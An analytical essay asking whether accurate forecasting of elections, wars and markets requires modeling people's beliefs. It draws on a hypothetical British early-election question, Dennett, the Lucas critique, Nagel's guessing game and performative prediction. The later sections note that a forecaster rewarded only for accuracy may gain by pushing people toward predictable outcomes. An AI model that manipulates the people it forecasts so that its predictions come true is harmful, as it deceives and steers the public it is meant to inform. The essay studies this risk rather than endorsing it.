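# Whether forecasting social and political events requires modeling human beliefs and reactions

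## The argument that forecasting human events means modeling minds

Forecasting social and political events means assigning probabilities to events that people cause, such as who wins an election, whether a ceasefire holds, how a court rules, or when a central bank cuts rates. Forecasters count how often similar events happened in the past, read polls and market prices, and try to work out what the people in charge believe and want. Psychologists call this last ability theory of mind, which means inferring what another agent believes, wants or intends and using that to explain or predict what the agent does.

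One argument is that forecasting social and political events requires theory of mind. People act on their beliefs, so anyone who forecasts their actions well must be modeling those beliefs. On this view, an AI system that learns to forecast such events will also learn theory of mind and how to anticipate a particular opponent.

The argument matters for the hope that AI forecasting will improve public decisions. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool that would give the probability of an event as easily as a web search, and as accurately as a superforecaster (a person with an unusually accurate record in past forecasting tournaments). Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that the world is safer if AI gets better at understanding and predicting events faster than it gets better at building new technologies. But if practice at forecasting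 also teaches a system to outmaneuver people, such a tool is more dangerous than it looks, especially if modeling people is very close to manipulating them, as the AI safety essay *Thoughts on Human Models* holds.

### One question and four ways to answer it

A forecaster might be asked whether Britain will hold an early general election by the end of June 2027. The last general election was in July 2024. *Burnham rules out early general election amid polling lead for Labour* (Lynch, Meakin-Durrant and Lithgow, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in 2026, says the next one will be in 2029. He can legally call one sooner, and a week later *Burnham 'leaving door open' for early general election in spring* (Herbert, 2026) cited reports that he was keeping May 2027 open.

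The quickest answer comes from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. British voters elected 21 parliaments from 1945 to 2019, and five of those gave way to another election within three years (in 1951, 1966, October 1974, 2017 and 2019). The current parliament will be almost exactly three years old at the end of June 2027, so the base rate for an election by then is about 24%. But this parliament has already lasted two years and five months, and only one of the 17 that lasted that long failed to reach three years, which lowers the rate to 6%. In that one case, in 2019, the election campaign had already begun by this stage. Choosing which parliaments to count is harder than the arithmetic, but neither step involves modeling anyone's beliefs.

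Polls and market prices are measured beliefs. They record what voters intend or what traders expect, so a forecaster can use them without inferring anyone's mind. On 4 November, Kellner's *Would Andy Burnham win an early election?* (2026) averaged polls from five firms and put Labour at 29%, up ten points since May, with the Conservatives at 22% and the populist party Reform UK at 21%. A forecaster could feed that lead into a statistical rule fitted to earlier prime ministers. Or the forecaster could look for a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and read the price as a probability. Solflare's *Will early elections in the UK be announced before 2027?* shows such a contract at 11%. The contract pays only if, before 1 January 2027, someone with the legal authority announces an actual date for an election at least 90 days ahead of the latest date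 the law allows. That is a different event from an election by June, so the 11% can't be used as the probability of one.

The decision is Burnham's, but nobody has recorded what he thinks of his chances, so the forecaster must infer it from his behavior and circumstances. Goddard (2026), in *Will Andy Burnham Call an Early Election?*, quotes him saying of the speculation that he can "knock that dead", but Kellner sets such denials aside because prime ministers issue them until they call an election. The forecaster therefore turns to the stakes. Burnham would be giving up a majority of 166 seats, as Paquet (2026) points out in *Will Andy Burnham really risk a spring 2027 general election?*, and projections disagree about what he would get in return. In September the polling firm More in Common had Labour on 250 seats in a parliament without a majority. Dunn (2026), in *Is Burnham right to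 rule out an early election?*, compared this with the case of Theresa May, whose lead going into the 2017 election did not guarantee her more seats. Kellner's own projection left Labour 12 seats short of a majority, with each point of national vote share worth around 20 seats. By 26 November PoliticsHome's *The Rundown Podcast* (2026) was discussing a projection that gave Labour an outright majority.

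A forecaster has to judge which of these Burnham believes and, just as important, what he wants. Kellner reasons that an election would be a success if Burnham mainly wants to keep his job, since Labour would remain by far the largest party, but that he risks disappointment if he wants a clear mandate for a bolder program. Two forecasters with identical polls can therefore make very different predictions because they attribute different aims to him.

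Suppose the forecaster is Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, who is considering an electoral pact with Reform. Kellner notes that Labour keeps many seats because the right splits its vote evenly, so a pact would make an early election more dangerous for Burnham. Badenoch needs two probabilities of an early election, one if she announces the pact and one if she does not. This is opponent modeling, which means predicting how a particular agent will act or respond in order to choose one's own action against or alongside it.

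Past records can mislead Badenoch when she is deciding what to do, even if they help a bystander forecast. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) distinguish P(Y | h, a) from P(Y | h, do(a)), where h is the history so far, a is a move and Y is the other person's response. Plain a means that an observer sees the move happen, while do(a) means that somebody sets it. In their example, negotiators concede when they already expect agreement, so a model can learn from transcripts that concessions come before deals without learning whether a concession would help in a different situation. Similarly, if parties make pacts mainly when an election looks near, the record will show pacts followed by elections even where the pact made the prime minister more reluctant to call one. A bystander could still forecast well from that pattern, but Badenoch would wrongly expect that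 making a pact would bring an election closer.

### Scoring the answers

Forecasters usually mark such answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 20% earns one of two scores:

No election: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04
Election: (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, told Harvard Kennedy School that good forecasting rests on calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Suppose someone had given every British parliament since 1945, at its start, a 24% chance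 of ending within three years. Their forecasts would have had near-perfect calibration, no resolution, and a Brier score of about 0.18, where lower is better and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Those forecasts would not have required modeling anyone's mind, but part of the dispute is whether they count as accurate.

### The argument in five steps

1. Elections, wars, market moves and policy changes consist of human decisions.
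2. People decide on the basis of what they believe and how they expect others to react.
3. An accurate forecast of such events therefore requires a representation of those beliefs and expectations.
4. Training a system for accuracy therefore unavoidably produces that representation.
5. The same representation serves opponent modeling, so a system that forecasts people well is already equipped to play against them.

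It is hard to dispute that people make decisions based on what they believe, though some political events, such as a prime minister falling ill, are not decisions. The first problem is in step 3, which moves from a claim about causes to a claim about forecasters. A forecaster can predict an outcome well without representing all of its causes. For example, drivers' mistaken beliefs about the road cause many crashes, but an insurer can estimate the cost of next year's crashes quite well from age, mileage and address. Steps 3 and 4 need a stronger claim than causation, which they make with the words "requires", "accurate" and "unavoidably".

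"Requires" could mean logically necessary, so that no forecaster could be accurate without representing beliefs. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and forecasts from base rates seem to provide many. It could also mean necessary for the best attainable accuracy. On this reading, forecasters who ignore beliefs may do fairly well but cannot match the best of those who model them. Testing this means comparing the best forecasts of each kind, and the answer may differ between elections and wars. Or "requires" could loosely mean that thinking about beliefs is useful. It sometimes helps, though it takes effort and can introduce errors, and other methods may help as much. Evidence for a weaker reading does not establish a stronger one. If thinking about Burnham's aims improved a forecast, that would show only that theory of mind is useful.

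The implications for training depend on the sense in which forecasting requires modeling beliefs. If representing beliefs is logically necessary, any training that produces an accurate forecaster also produces theory of mind. If it is necessary only for the highest accuracy, a moderately accurate forecaster could do without it and still be good enough for a ministry to use. If it is merely useful, training may produce a forecaster that represents beliefs or one that relies on a simpler method.

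Whether a forecaster counts as accurate depends on the conditions as well as the threshold. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) examined language models that predict human behavior from written descriptions of experiments, without any psychological theory. The models often relied on accidental patterns in the data, and under new experimental conditions their predictions could be badly wrong, sometimes reversing the true relationship. This gives step 3 some support, since its defender can argue that a forecaster without a theory of people looks accurate only until the situation changes. According to Forethought's 2026 sketches, some of the most important questions are also among those where base rates help least. Step 3 is most plausible if "accurate" means accurate in unfamiliar circumstances. It still needs evidence there, because a wrong theory of what somebody believes also fails when circumstances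 are unfamiliar.

*Thoughts on Human Models* offers support both for and against the word "unavoidably". It uses "human models" broadly, for models of people's preferences and of other aspects of their thinking or behavior. It grants that modeling people could be the best way to perform well on various tasks, and that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about whoever designed them. But it also proposes making human models less likely to arise by default, for instance by training a system in a procedurally generated virtual world, without human text and video. This implies that the extent to which a system models people is a matter of degree and depends on the training data as well as the task. Today's AI forecasters complicate step 4 further. They are mostly language models, trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone set them a forecasting question, so they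 may already have a theory of mind. Finding one inside a trained forecaster would then prove little, because supporting step 4 requires showing a difference between the model before and after it was trained to forecast.

### Explicit and implicit models

A predictor can model beliefs explicitly or implicitly. An explicit model has a part that stands for the belief, such as a spreadsheet cell labeled "Burnham's estimate of his chance of a majority", and changing that cell changes the forecast. In an implicit model, the predictor's internal workings (in a neural network, its weights and activity) carry the same information and put it to the same use, but nobody placed or labeled it there, and nobody can see it in the output. Forethought's 2024 essay describes a hypothetical AI that learns to predict the stock market and develops all sorts of interesting hypotheses about the world, while its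 developer sees only projected prices.

A forecast alone often does not show whether the system that made it models anyone's beliefs. Two systems might both give an 8% chance of an election by June, one by looking up the poll lead and the age of the parliament in a table, and the other by estimating how well Burnham thinks he would do. Their forecasts differ when his beliefs differ from the public record. If Labour's private polling shows it losing ground in its marginal seats while its published lead holds steady, the table still gives 8%, but a system that tracks what Burnham has seen gives a lower probability.

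Someone could patch the table with a column for private polls, another for who has read them, and so on. If the patched table passed every such test and also predicted what Burnham would say he believed, it would differ from a model of his beliefs only in form. Allowing implicit models therefore makes step 3 much harder to refute. It could also make step 3 uninformative, because the step is true by definition if predicting people well counts as having a model of their beliefs. Step 3 has content only if an accurate forecaster could conceivably lack the model, and if researchers have some test for the model other than accuracy.

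### From forecasting people to playing against them

Step 5 can fail even if the earlier steps hold, because someone could know what Burnham believes today without knowing how he would respond to a pact. Researchers have seldom tested the connection between the two. Jiang and Wang audited work on systems that model other agents and sorted 106 studies by their main evaluation. Of these, 25 tested whether the system could infer what another agent currently thinks or feels, 40 tested whether it achieved its goal, and 32 tested whether it could predict what followed actions in recorded data. Only nine measured how a real person responded to an action that the system or the experimenter had chosen, and only two of those nine scored a proper forecast of the response. The sample does not cover the whole field, and one author, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed every entry, although a second checked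 the decisive cases blind. Some of these systems may also predict responses to their own moves well, even though the studies did not test this.

In practice, a system can also have one of these skills without the other. Jiang and Wang point out that a negotiation assistant can get a good deal without accurately predicting the other side's response. The reverse happened in one of their two qualifying studies, an experiment in which a program chose the next step in a tutoring task. Predictions of learners' behavior improved on data that the model had not seen, but the teaching policy that the researchers selected did worse.

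## When knowing what people believe improves a forecast

Step 3 is the claim that forecasting human decisions accurately requires representing what people believe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called the everyday method behind this idea the intentional stance. Someone using it treats a person as a rational agent, works out what that person ought to believe given their place in the world, then what they ought to want, and predicts that they will act on those beliefs to get what they want. The alternatives are to predict from the laws of physics or to assume that a thing will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring.

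### Dennett's Martians

Dennett takes up an objection from another philosopher, Robert Nozick. In this thought experiment, Martians are so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They track every particle on Wall Street and can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without treating anyone as a trader who believes or wants something.

Dennett grants that the Martians might manage this, but argues that they would miss something real. If a broker phones in an order for General Motors stock, the Martians can foresee how each finger will move on the telephone. Countless other motions, even by other people, would have placed the same order and moved the market in the same way. Only someone who thinks about what brokers believe and want can see what these motions have in common.

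He then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. Mrs. Gardner answers the phone, learns that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human, who overhears her, predicts that a car will pull up with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

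This is a good argument about explanation, since someone who knew every trajectory but had no concept of an order would not understand why the market moved. But it doesn't show that prediction requires beliefs, because the Martian also gets the right answer without them. Dennett's practical claim that the intentional stance is often the only workable method for people supports step 3 better. However, he compares only two predictors. A third might be a neighbor who has noticed that a car arrives within an hour of most early-evening calls. She tracks no particles and attributes no beliefs, yet she would predict the car well, though not the wine.

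A defender of Dennett could reply that the neighbor relies on the intentional stance indirectly, because "order", "attack" and "election" are categories that already group physical movements by what people mean by them. That seems right, but whoever compiled the records did the grouping, so a forecaster can count past attacks without representing what any particular leader believes.

Forecasting by counting past cases does worst when there are none to count. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Nothing like this has happened, yet anyone can predict that the president would relieve him of his duties pending investigations, and that newspapers would run editorials and letters about it. Dennett calls predicting people's actions from their beliefs and desires the intentional stance. It is much weaker on details.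 Dennett says it cannot predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though it can rule many out.

He also gives an example in which attributing beliefs doesn't improve a prediction. A lectern could be described as a rational agent that wants to stay at the center of the civilized world and believes it is already there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that. We can apply the same test to human beliefs by calculating how much they add to what the forecaster already knew.

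### What a belief is worth

Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, X everything the forecaster can observe, and B the belief of the person who decides. E[Y | X] is the best possible forecast from X alone. Under the Brier score, learning B improves the expected score by

E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] − E[(Y − E[Y | X, B])²] = E[(E[Y | X, B] − E[Y | X])²]

The left side is the error without the belief minus the error with it. The right side is the average squared change in the forecast from learning the belief. Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, give ways to estimate this quantity from data and note that it is zero exactly when the two forecasts always agree. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove more generally that, under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, extra information never makes an ideal forecaster worse on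 average, and that it adds nothing exactly when it is independent of the outcome once X is known.

Knowing what people believe can therefore be useless to a forecaster in two situations. In the first, everyone in the same circumstances believes the same thing, as people in a burning building all believe they should leave. In the second, people believe different things but act alike, as legislators do when they vote with their party whatever they privately think of a bill.

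Suppose a leader is deciding whether to attack a rival. He will attack with probability 0.8 if he believes nobody will help the rival, and 0.1 if he doesn't, and there is a 50% chance that he believes it. A forecaster who knows only these probabilities should say 0.45. Learning whether he believes it would let the forecaster say 0.8 or 0.1 instead, which improves the expected score by 0.35², or 0.1225.

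Now suppose that the forecaster can see whether the leader is moving troops to the border, and that this reveals his belief with 95% reliability. If the troops move, the probability of an attack is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765. If they stay, it is 0.135. (This assumes that the troop movements carry no other news about the attack.)

| What the forecaster knows | Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
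|---|---|---|
| Only the overall odds | 0.45 | 0.2475 |
| Troop movements | 0.765 or 0.135 | 0.148 |
| The leader's belief | 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.125 |

Learning the belief now improves the score by only about 0.023. The belief still matters just as much to the leader's decision, but the forecaster has already gotten about four-fifths of the belief's predictive value from the troop movements. With a long enough list of past crises, a forecaster could get 0.765 and 0.135 by counting, even if the list didn't record beliefs.

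### Inferring a belief adds no information

The calculation assumes that the forecaster has measured the belief, for example by reading an intercepted cable. A forecaster who infers the belief from troop movements still has only the troop movements as evidence. The inferred belief is a function of X, so it cannot improve an ideal forecaster's prediction. The same is true of beliefs inferred by Dennett's method, in which the forecaster works them out from the person's circumstances.

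Inferring beliefs can still help real forecasters, who are not ideal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. By the standard mathematical definition, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but nobody with limited computing power can use it. The paper instead defines information relative to the prediction rules a forecaster can apply. By this definition, decrypting a message creates usable information, even though it adds nothing that wasn't already in the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about any feature a researcher derives from existing data.

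Theory of mind may make forecasting easier by reducing a mass of speeches, budgets and troop movements to the answer to one question, such as whether a leader thinks his rival is alone. That would make it useful, perhaps very useful, but other summaries of the same evidence might work as well. Even if the summary is useful, a particular system might not use it. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a variable's value to the best possible predictor from how much a given algorithm relies on it, and notes that an algorithm may make little use of a very valuable variable.

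Inferring a leader's belief can also make a forecast worse. Suppose that troop movements match the belief only 60% of the time, but the forecaster treats them as proof. The forecaster then says 0.8 or 0.1 when the correct probabilities are 0.52 and 0.38. The expected Brier score is 0.321, which is worse than the 0.2475 from ignoring both the troops and the belief. Holzmann and Eulert's result applies only to forecasters who give their information the right weight.

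### When a new policy changes what people expect

Counting past crises works only as long as troop movements are related to the leader's beliefs as they were in those crises. Suppose the leader learns of his rival's satellites and begins moving troops as a bluff, so the movements become uninformative. The right forecast is now 0.45 every time, but a forecaster who relies on the old counts still gives 0.765 or 0.135 and gets an expected score of 0.347. A forecaster who models the leader's beliefs might foresee the bluff. They could then stop inferring his beliefs from troop movements but still use what they know about how his beliefs affect his decision to attack.

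The economist Robert Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a new policy changes the relationships economists estimated under the old policy and planned to use to predict the new one's effects. Economic models describe how people decide what to spend, produce and invest. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which a new policy changes. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

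His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the pattern in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment and higher output. Governments seemed to be able to buy one with the other. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product rise but cannot tell at first whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They assume it is partly each, and produce somewhat more. Output therefore rises only when inflation is higher than sellers expected:

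output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. Output is then 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below trend in years with no inflation. An economist who ignores expectations fits a line to these records and gets output = 0.5 × inflation − 1. If the government then decides to run inflation at 6% permanently, the economist will use the line to predict output 2% above trend every year. That is correct in the first year if people still expect 2%, but once they expect 6%, output returns to trend while inflation stays at 6%. The slope can also change. If the new policy makes inflation more erratic, sellers will attribute more of any price rise to inflation, and s will fall.

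In another of Lucas's examples, the government offers firms a tax credit for buying equipment. The usual method of estimating the credit's effect implicitly assumed that firms would expect it to be permanent. But if firms know that the credit is usually off for five years and then on for one, they hurry to buy before it disappears. Lucas calculated that switching on a credit at the same rate would then raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the usual method implied, and about seven times as much in the most extreme case.

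This is the main reason to think that a forecaster without a model of beliefs will fail in new situations. A published forecast, a new law or a new weapon can also change expectations. But Lucas wrote that his critique is "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. Forecasters at the time were already adjusting their equations after a run of errors, which let them follow a changing relationship without explaining it. In the inflation example, a forecaster who lowers the line by the size of last year's miss is wrong by two points in the year when expectations catch up, and right again the year after.

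That may be good enough for a bystander, but a finance minister deciding whether to adopt 6% inflation needs the answer beforehand. Like Badenoch, the minister is asking what would happen if somebody made a particular move. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, draws this distinction between forecasts and counterfactuals in the debate over Lucas's method. He suggests modeling the government's choice of policy too, which can improve forecasts.

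Another reply is that stable patterns often survive a change of policy. Lucas showed that a new policy can break a pattern, but the break can be small. If the government in the example had raised inflation from 2% to 2.5%, the old line would have been wrong by a quarter of a point, which is hard to notice in real data. Keynesian economists tested whether changes in policy and in people's behavior explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and generally concluded that they did not.

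Lucas thought that people's responses become predictable only when they and the forecaster understand the policy in the same way, so a model of beliefs will not always help. If a government makes unannounced changes with no pattern to them, he doubted that any conceivable model could forecast the result. Modeling beliefs works best when the government announces a clear rule and people understand it, which is also when their expectations are easiest to work out.

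### Guessing what others will guess

Step 3 should be hardest to avoid when the outcome consists only of people's guesses about each other. Keynes (1936), in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice, so competitors focus on "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be" rather than picking the faces they find prettiest or the ones they think most people do. Similarly, he wrote, it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment that you think is worth 30 if you also think the market will value it at 20 in three months.

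Economists study this with a simpler game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so you should pick 33.3. If they all work that out and pick 33.3, you should pick 22.2, and if they all pick 22.2, you should pick 14.8. Each further step of reasoning multiplies the number by two-thirds. If everyone reasons perfectly and knows that everyone else does, the only stable choice is 0.

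Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this game in four groups, for a prize of about $13 a round. Nobody chose 0 in the first round, and the average was 36.7. Many choices fell near 33 or 22, as though people were taking one or two steps of reasoning, and few went further. Perfect rationality is a poor model of these players because it predicts an average of 0. Assuming that they do not think at all gives 50, which is much closer to the actual average.

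Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The average fell every time, in one group from 39.7 to 28.6, 20.2 and 16.7. A forecaster could predict each new average by multiplying the last one by some number. The number could come from a theory of how players reason, or simply from how fast the average fell in the other three groups. Applied to the 12 averages from rounds two to four, these methods perform as follows:

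| How the forecaster chooses the multiplier | Multiplier | Average miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1 | 9.2 |
| Average fall in the other three groups | 0.57 to 0.67 | 3.3 |
| Assume players take one step from the last average | 0.67 | 2.6 |
| Assume players take two steps from the last average | 0.44 | 5.2 |

The forecaster who uses only the records, without considering anyone's reasoning, misses by 3.3 points. Assuming that people reason one step ahead makes the forecast slightly more accurate. Assuming two steps makes it clearly less accurate, even though Nagel found that two steps was the most common depth in these later rounds, because the people who chose higher numbers pulled the average up. A forecaster would need the records to know whether to assume one step or two.

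The players may not have been modeling each other much either. Nagel found no tendency for most players to reason more deeply as the game went on. A simple learning rule explained their later choices better. Under this rule, players who had aimed too high relative to the previous average aim lower next time, and those who had aimed too low aim higher. About 73% of the changes she examined fitted the rule.

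Records of past choices are not enough to forecast the result when the rules of the game change. Nagel also ran the game with other groups, using one-half and four-thirds of the average in place of two-thirds. Someone who had seen only the two-thirds game, and didn't know why people chose as they did, could do no better than predict its average of 36.7 again. The actual first-round averages were 27.1 for one-half and 60.1 for four-thirds.

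A forecaster who understood the game could have used the same records better. If every player started from 50 and took 0.76 of a step, the average would be 36.7, since 50 × (2/3)^0.76 = 36.7. Using 0.76 of a step for the new games predicts averages of 29.5 for the one-half game and 62.2 for the four-thirds game, both within three points of the actual results. With records from many versions of the game, a forecaster could fit a curve and do without the theory. Fitting one to only two versions is risky, because a straight line through the one-half and two-thirds results predicts an average of 75 for the four-thirds game.

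## When people react to the forecast itself

Nagel's players heard no forecast of the average, which was 36.7. If she had announced that number beforehand and everyone had believed her, they would have picked two-thirds of it, about 24.5, and the forecast would have been about 12 points too high. Announcing 24.5 instead would have brought the average down to about 16. If everyone believes the forecast, the only one that can come true is 0, because no other number equals two-thirds of itself.

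Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagines a sound bank in 1932. A false rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors line up to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. The rumor comes true because people believed it. In a footnote, Merton calls the reverse case a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes people's behavior. An election forecast could work either way. If it shows a candidate well ahead, some voters may join the winning side (a bandwagon effect), while others may rally to her opponent (an underdog effect) or decide that the leader can win without their votes.

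Merton remarks that the person who predicted the bank's collapse will cite it as proof that he was right from the beginning. He would also earn an excellent Brier score, although he was wrong about the bank's finances and may never have considered how its depositors would react.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. A forecaster could adjust for the public's reaction, but the public would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that under certain conditions at least one forecast will still be correct after the public reacts to it.

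*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out the proof that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it, provided the outcome varies with the forecast without jumps. The reaction function R describes how people's behavior changes with the forecast, so a published forecast P leads to the outcome R(P). The forecast comes true if P = R(P), which mathematicians call a fixed point. On a graph of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, the diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because R(0) cannot be below 0, and ends on or below it, because R(1) cannot be above 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of several parties.

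Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that a bandwagon effect adds a fifth of a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%:

V = 0.52 + 0.2(P − 0.5)

If the forecaster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 52.4%. To find the forecast that comes true, set V equal to P:

P = 0.42 + 0.2P, so P = 0.42 / 0.8 = 0.525

With an underdog effect of the same size, V = 0.52 − 0.2(P − 0.5), and the answer is 0.62 / 1.2, or about 51.7%.

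The proof assumes that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Suppose Burnham wants to catch the Conservatives unprepared, so he will call an early election if the published probability of one is below 50%, and otherwise he won't. Then no published probability is right, because any forecast below 50% leads to an early election and any forecast of 50% or more prevents one.

In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, John Barrow of the University of Sussex went further and objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to choices at all, because choices are discrete. Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed Barrow's book *Impossibility*, thought this missed the point. The objection matters little for a large electorate. If 52.5% of the voters is not a whole number, rounding it changes the forecast by at most half a vote. The objection matters more when one person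 decides, as Burnham does. Even then, a self-consistent probability exists if the chance that he will call an election changes smoothly with the forecast, perhaps because nobody, including Burnham, is sure how much surprise is worth.

Another difficulty is that there may be several such forecasts, since the theorem guarantees only that at least one exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If all the depositors believe a forecast that everyone will withdraw, they withdraw, and if they all believe a forecast that nobody will, they leave their money in the bank. Either forecast would come true, so a forecaster whom everyone believes effectively decides whether the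 bank survives.

Palacio-Vera also objects that the forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. If only half the voters in the bandwagon example paid attention to the forecast, the 0.2 would become 0.1 and the right forecast would be 52.2%. In some economies, even perfect knowledge would not be enough. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

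### Finding it without a theory of voters

The theorem requires only R, which relates forecasts to outcomes. The forecaster can use R without knowing why people react. These results may at first seem to support step 3, because the forecaster now has to know how people will respond to hearing the forecast. But modeling the voters, by asking who likes to back a winner and who would stay at home, is only one way to find that out.

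A forecaster may not need to know R. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a forecaster keeps refitting a model to the latest results. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the election example, refitting means publishing the last result as the next forecast. The table shows the candidate's vote share in a series of otherwise identical elections, starting from a forecast of 50%. The last column has a much stronger underdog effect, where each point the forecast rises above 50% lowers the candidate's vote share by 1.5 points.

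| Election | Bandwagon (0.2) | Underdog (−0.2) | Strong underdog (−1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Second | 52.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Third | 52.48% | 51.68% | 53.5% |
| Fourth | 52.496% | 51.664% | 46.75% |
| Forecast that would come true | 52.5% | 51.67% | 50.8% |

In the first two columns, each refit removes four-fifths of the remaining error, though the forecaster never asks why anybody changes their vote. In the last column, the errors grow. A forecast of 50.8% would come true there too, but each refit moves the forecast further from that number. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) had already warned against confusing the existence of a forecast that would come true with the ability to reach it by refitting. The philosopher Roger Buck had taken their theorem to be about a series of adjusted forecasts that gradually approaches the public's response.

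Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable forecast if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss (the penalty for errors) curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, which means that changing the forecast by one point must change the outcome by less than one point. The bandwagon example meets this condition because its ε is 0.2. If ε reaches γ/β, refitting can fail to converge.

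A forecaster facing the strong underdog effect could succeed without a theory of voters. A forecast of 52% led to a result of 49%, and a forecast of 49% led to 53.5%. On a straight line through those two points, the forecast equals the result at 50.8%. This works because the reaction in the example is a straight line. If it were curved, the forecaster could fit a curve with data from more elections.

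*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops the requirement that the reaction be weak or even continuous. It proves that a forecaster who learns only from outcomes can become calibrated if the forecasts include some randomness. In the case where Burnham wants surprise, the forecaster would randomly publish either 50% or very slightly less. Over many such decisions, an election would follow about half the forecasts, so the forecaster would be calibrated. But the forecasts would be useless, because their Brier score would be 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%.

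In Perdomo's own example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. The calibrated forecaster again hovers around 50% and scores about 0.25. Someone who publishes 0% gets a better score, 0.01, because the event then almost never happens. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) likewise shows that refitting can settle on a forecast far less accurate than the best one. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy may therefore do better by pushing people toward a predictable outcome, which takes a different skill from predicting what they will do.

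All these methods need many rounds of forecasting under stable conditions. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same reaction. That assumption fails if voters stop trusting the forecaster after a badly wrong forecast, or if a new policy changes what they expect, as in the Lucas critique. Even for the simplest test, that forecasts match outcomes on average, the 2025 result guarantees an error below five percentage points with 95% confidence only after about 25,000 rounds. Most forecasters would need far fewer than this worst-case figure, but Britain has held only 22 general elections since 1945. The methods suit schools better, because schools can predict results for thousands of students a year and give extra attention to those below a cutoff.

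Step 3 is again most plausible where there are no past cases to learn from, such as the first time somebody publishes an influential forecast of a new kind. A central bank deciding whether to announce that a lender may fail can't learn by trial and error, because the first announcement could cause the lender to fail.

### How strongly people react

Whether this matters in practice depends on how strongly people react to a forecast. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) measured the reaction to election forecasts. In its first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, and others saw the chance of winning implied by the same polls, which made the race look much less close. People told that she would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%, while people told that she had an 87% chance of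 winning expected her to get 64.6% of the vote.

The second experiment tested behavior in a game with 1,171 participants. In each round, they joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it, which raised its chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly set forecast of each team's vote share and chance of winning. When the forecast chance of winning was 20 points from even, participants voted 3.4% less (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 5.1%), and at 40 points they voted 6.9% less. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, so people may react least to the kind of forecast in the textbook example.

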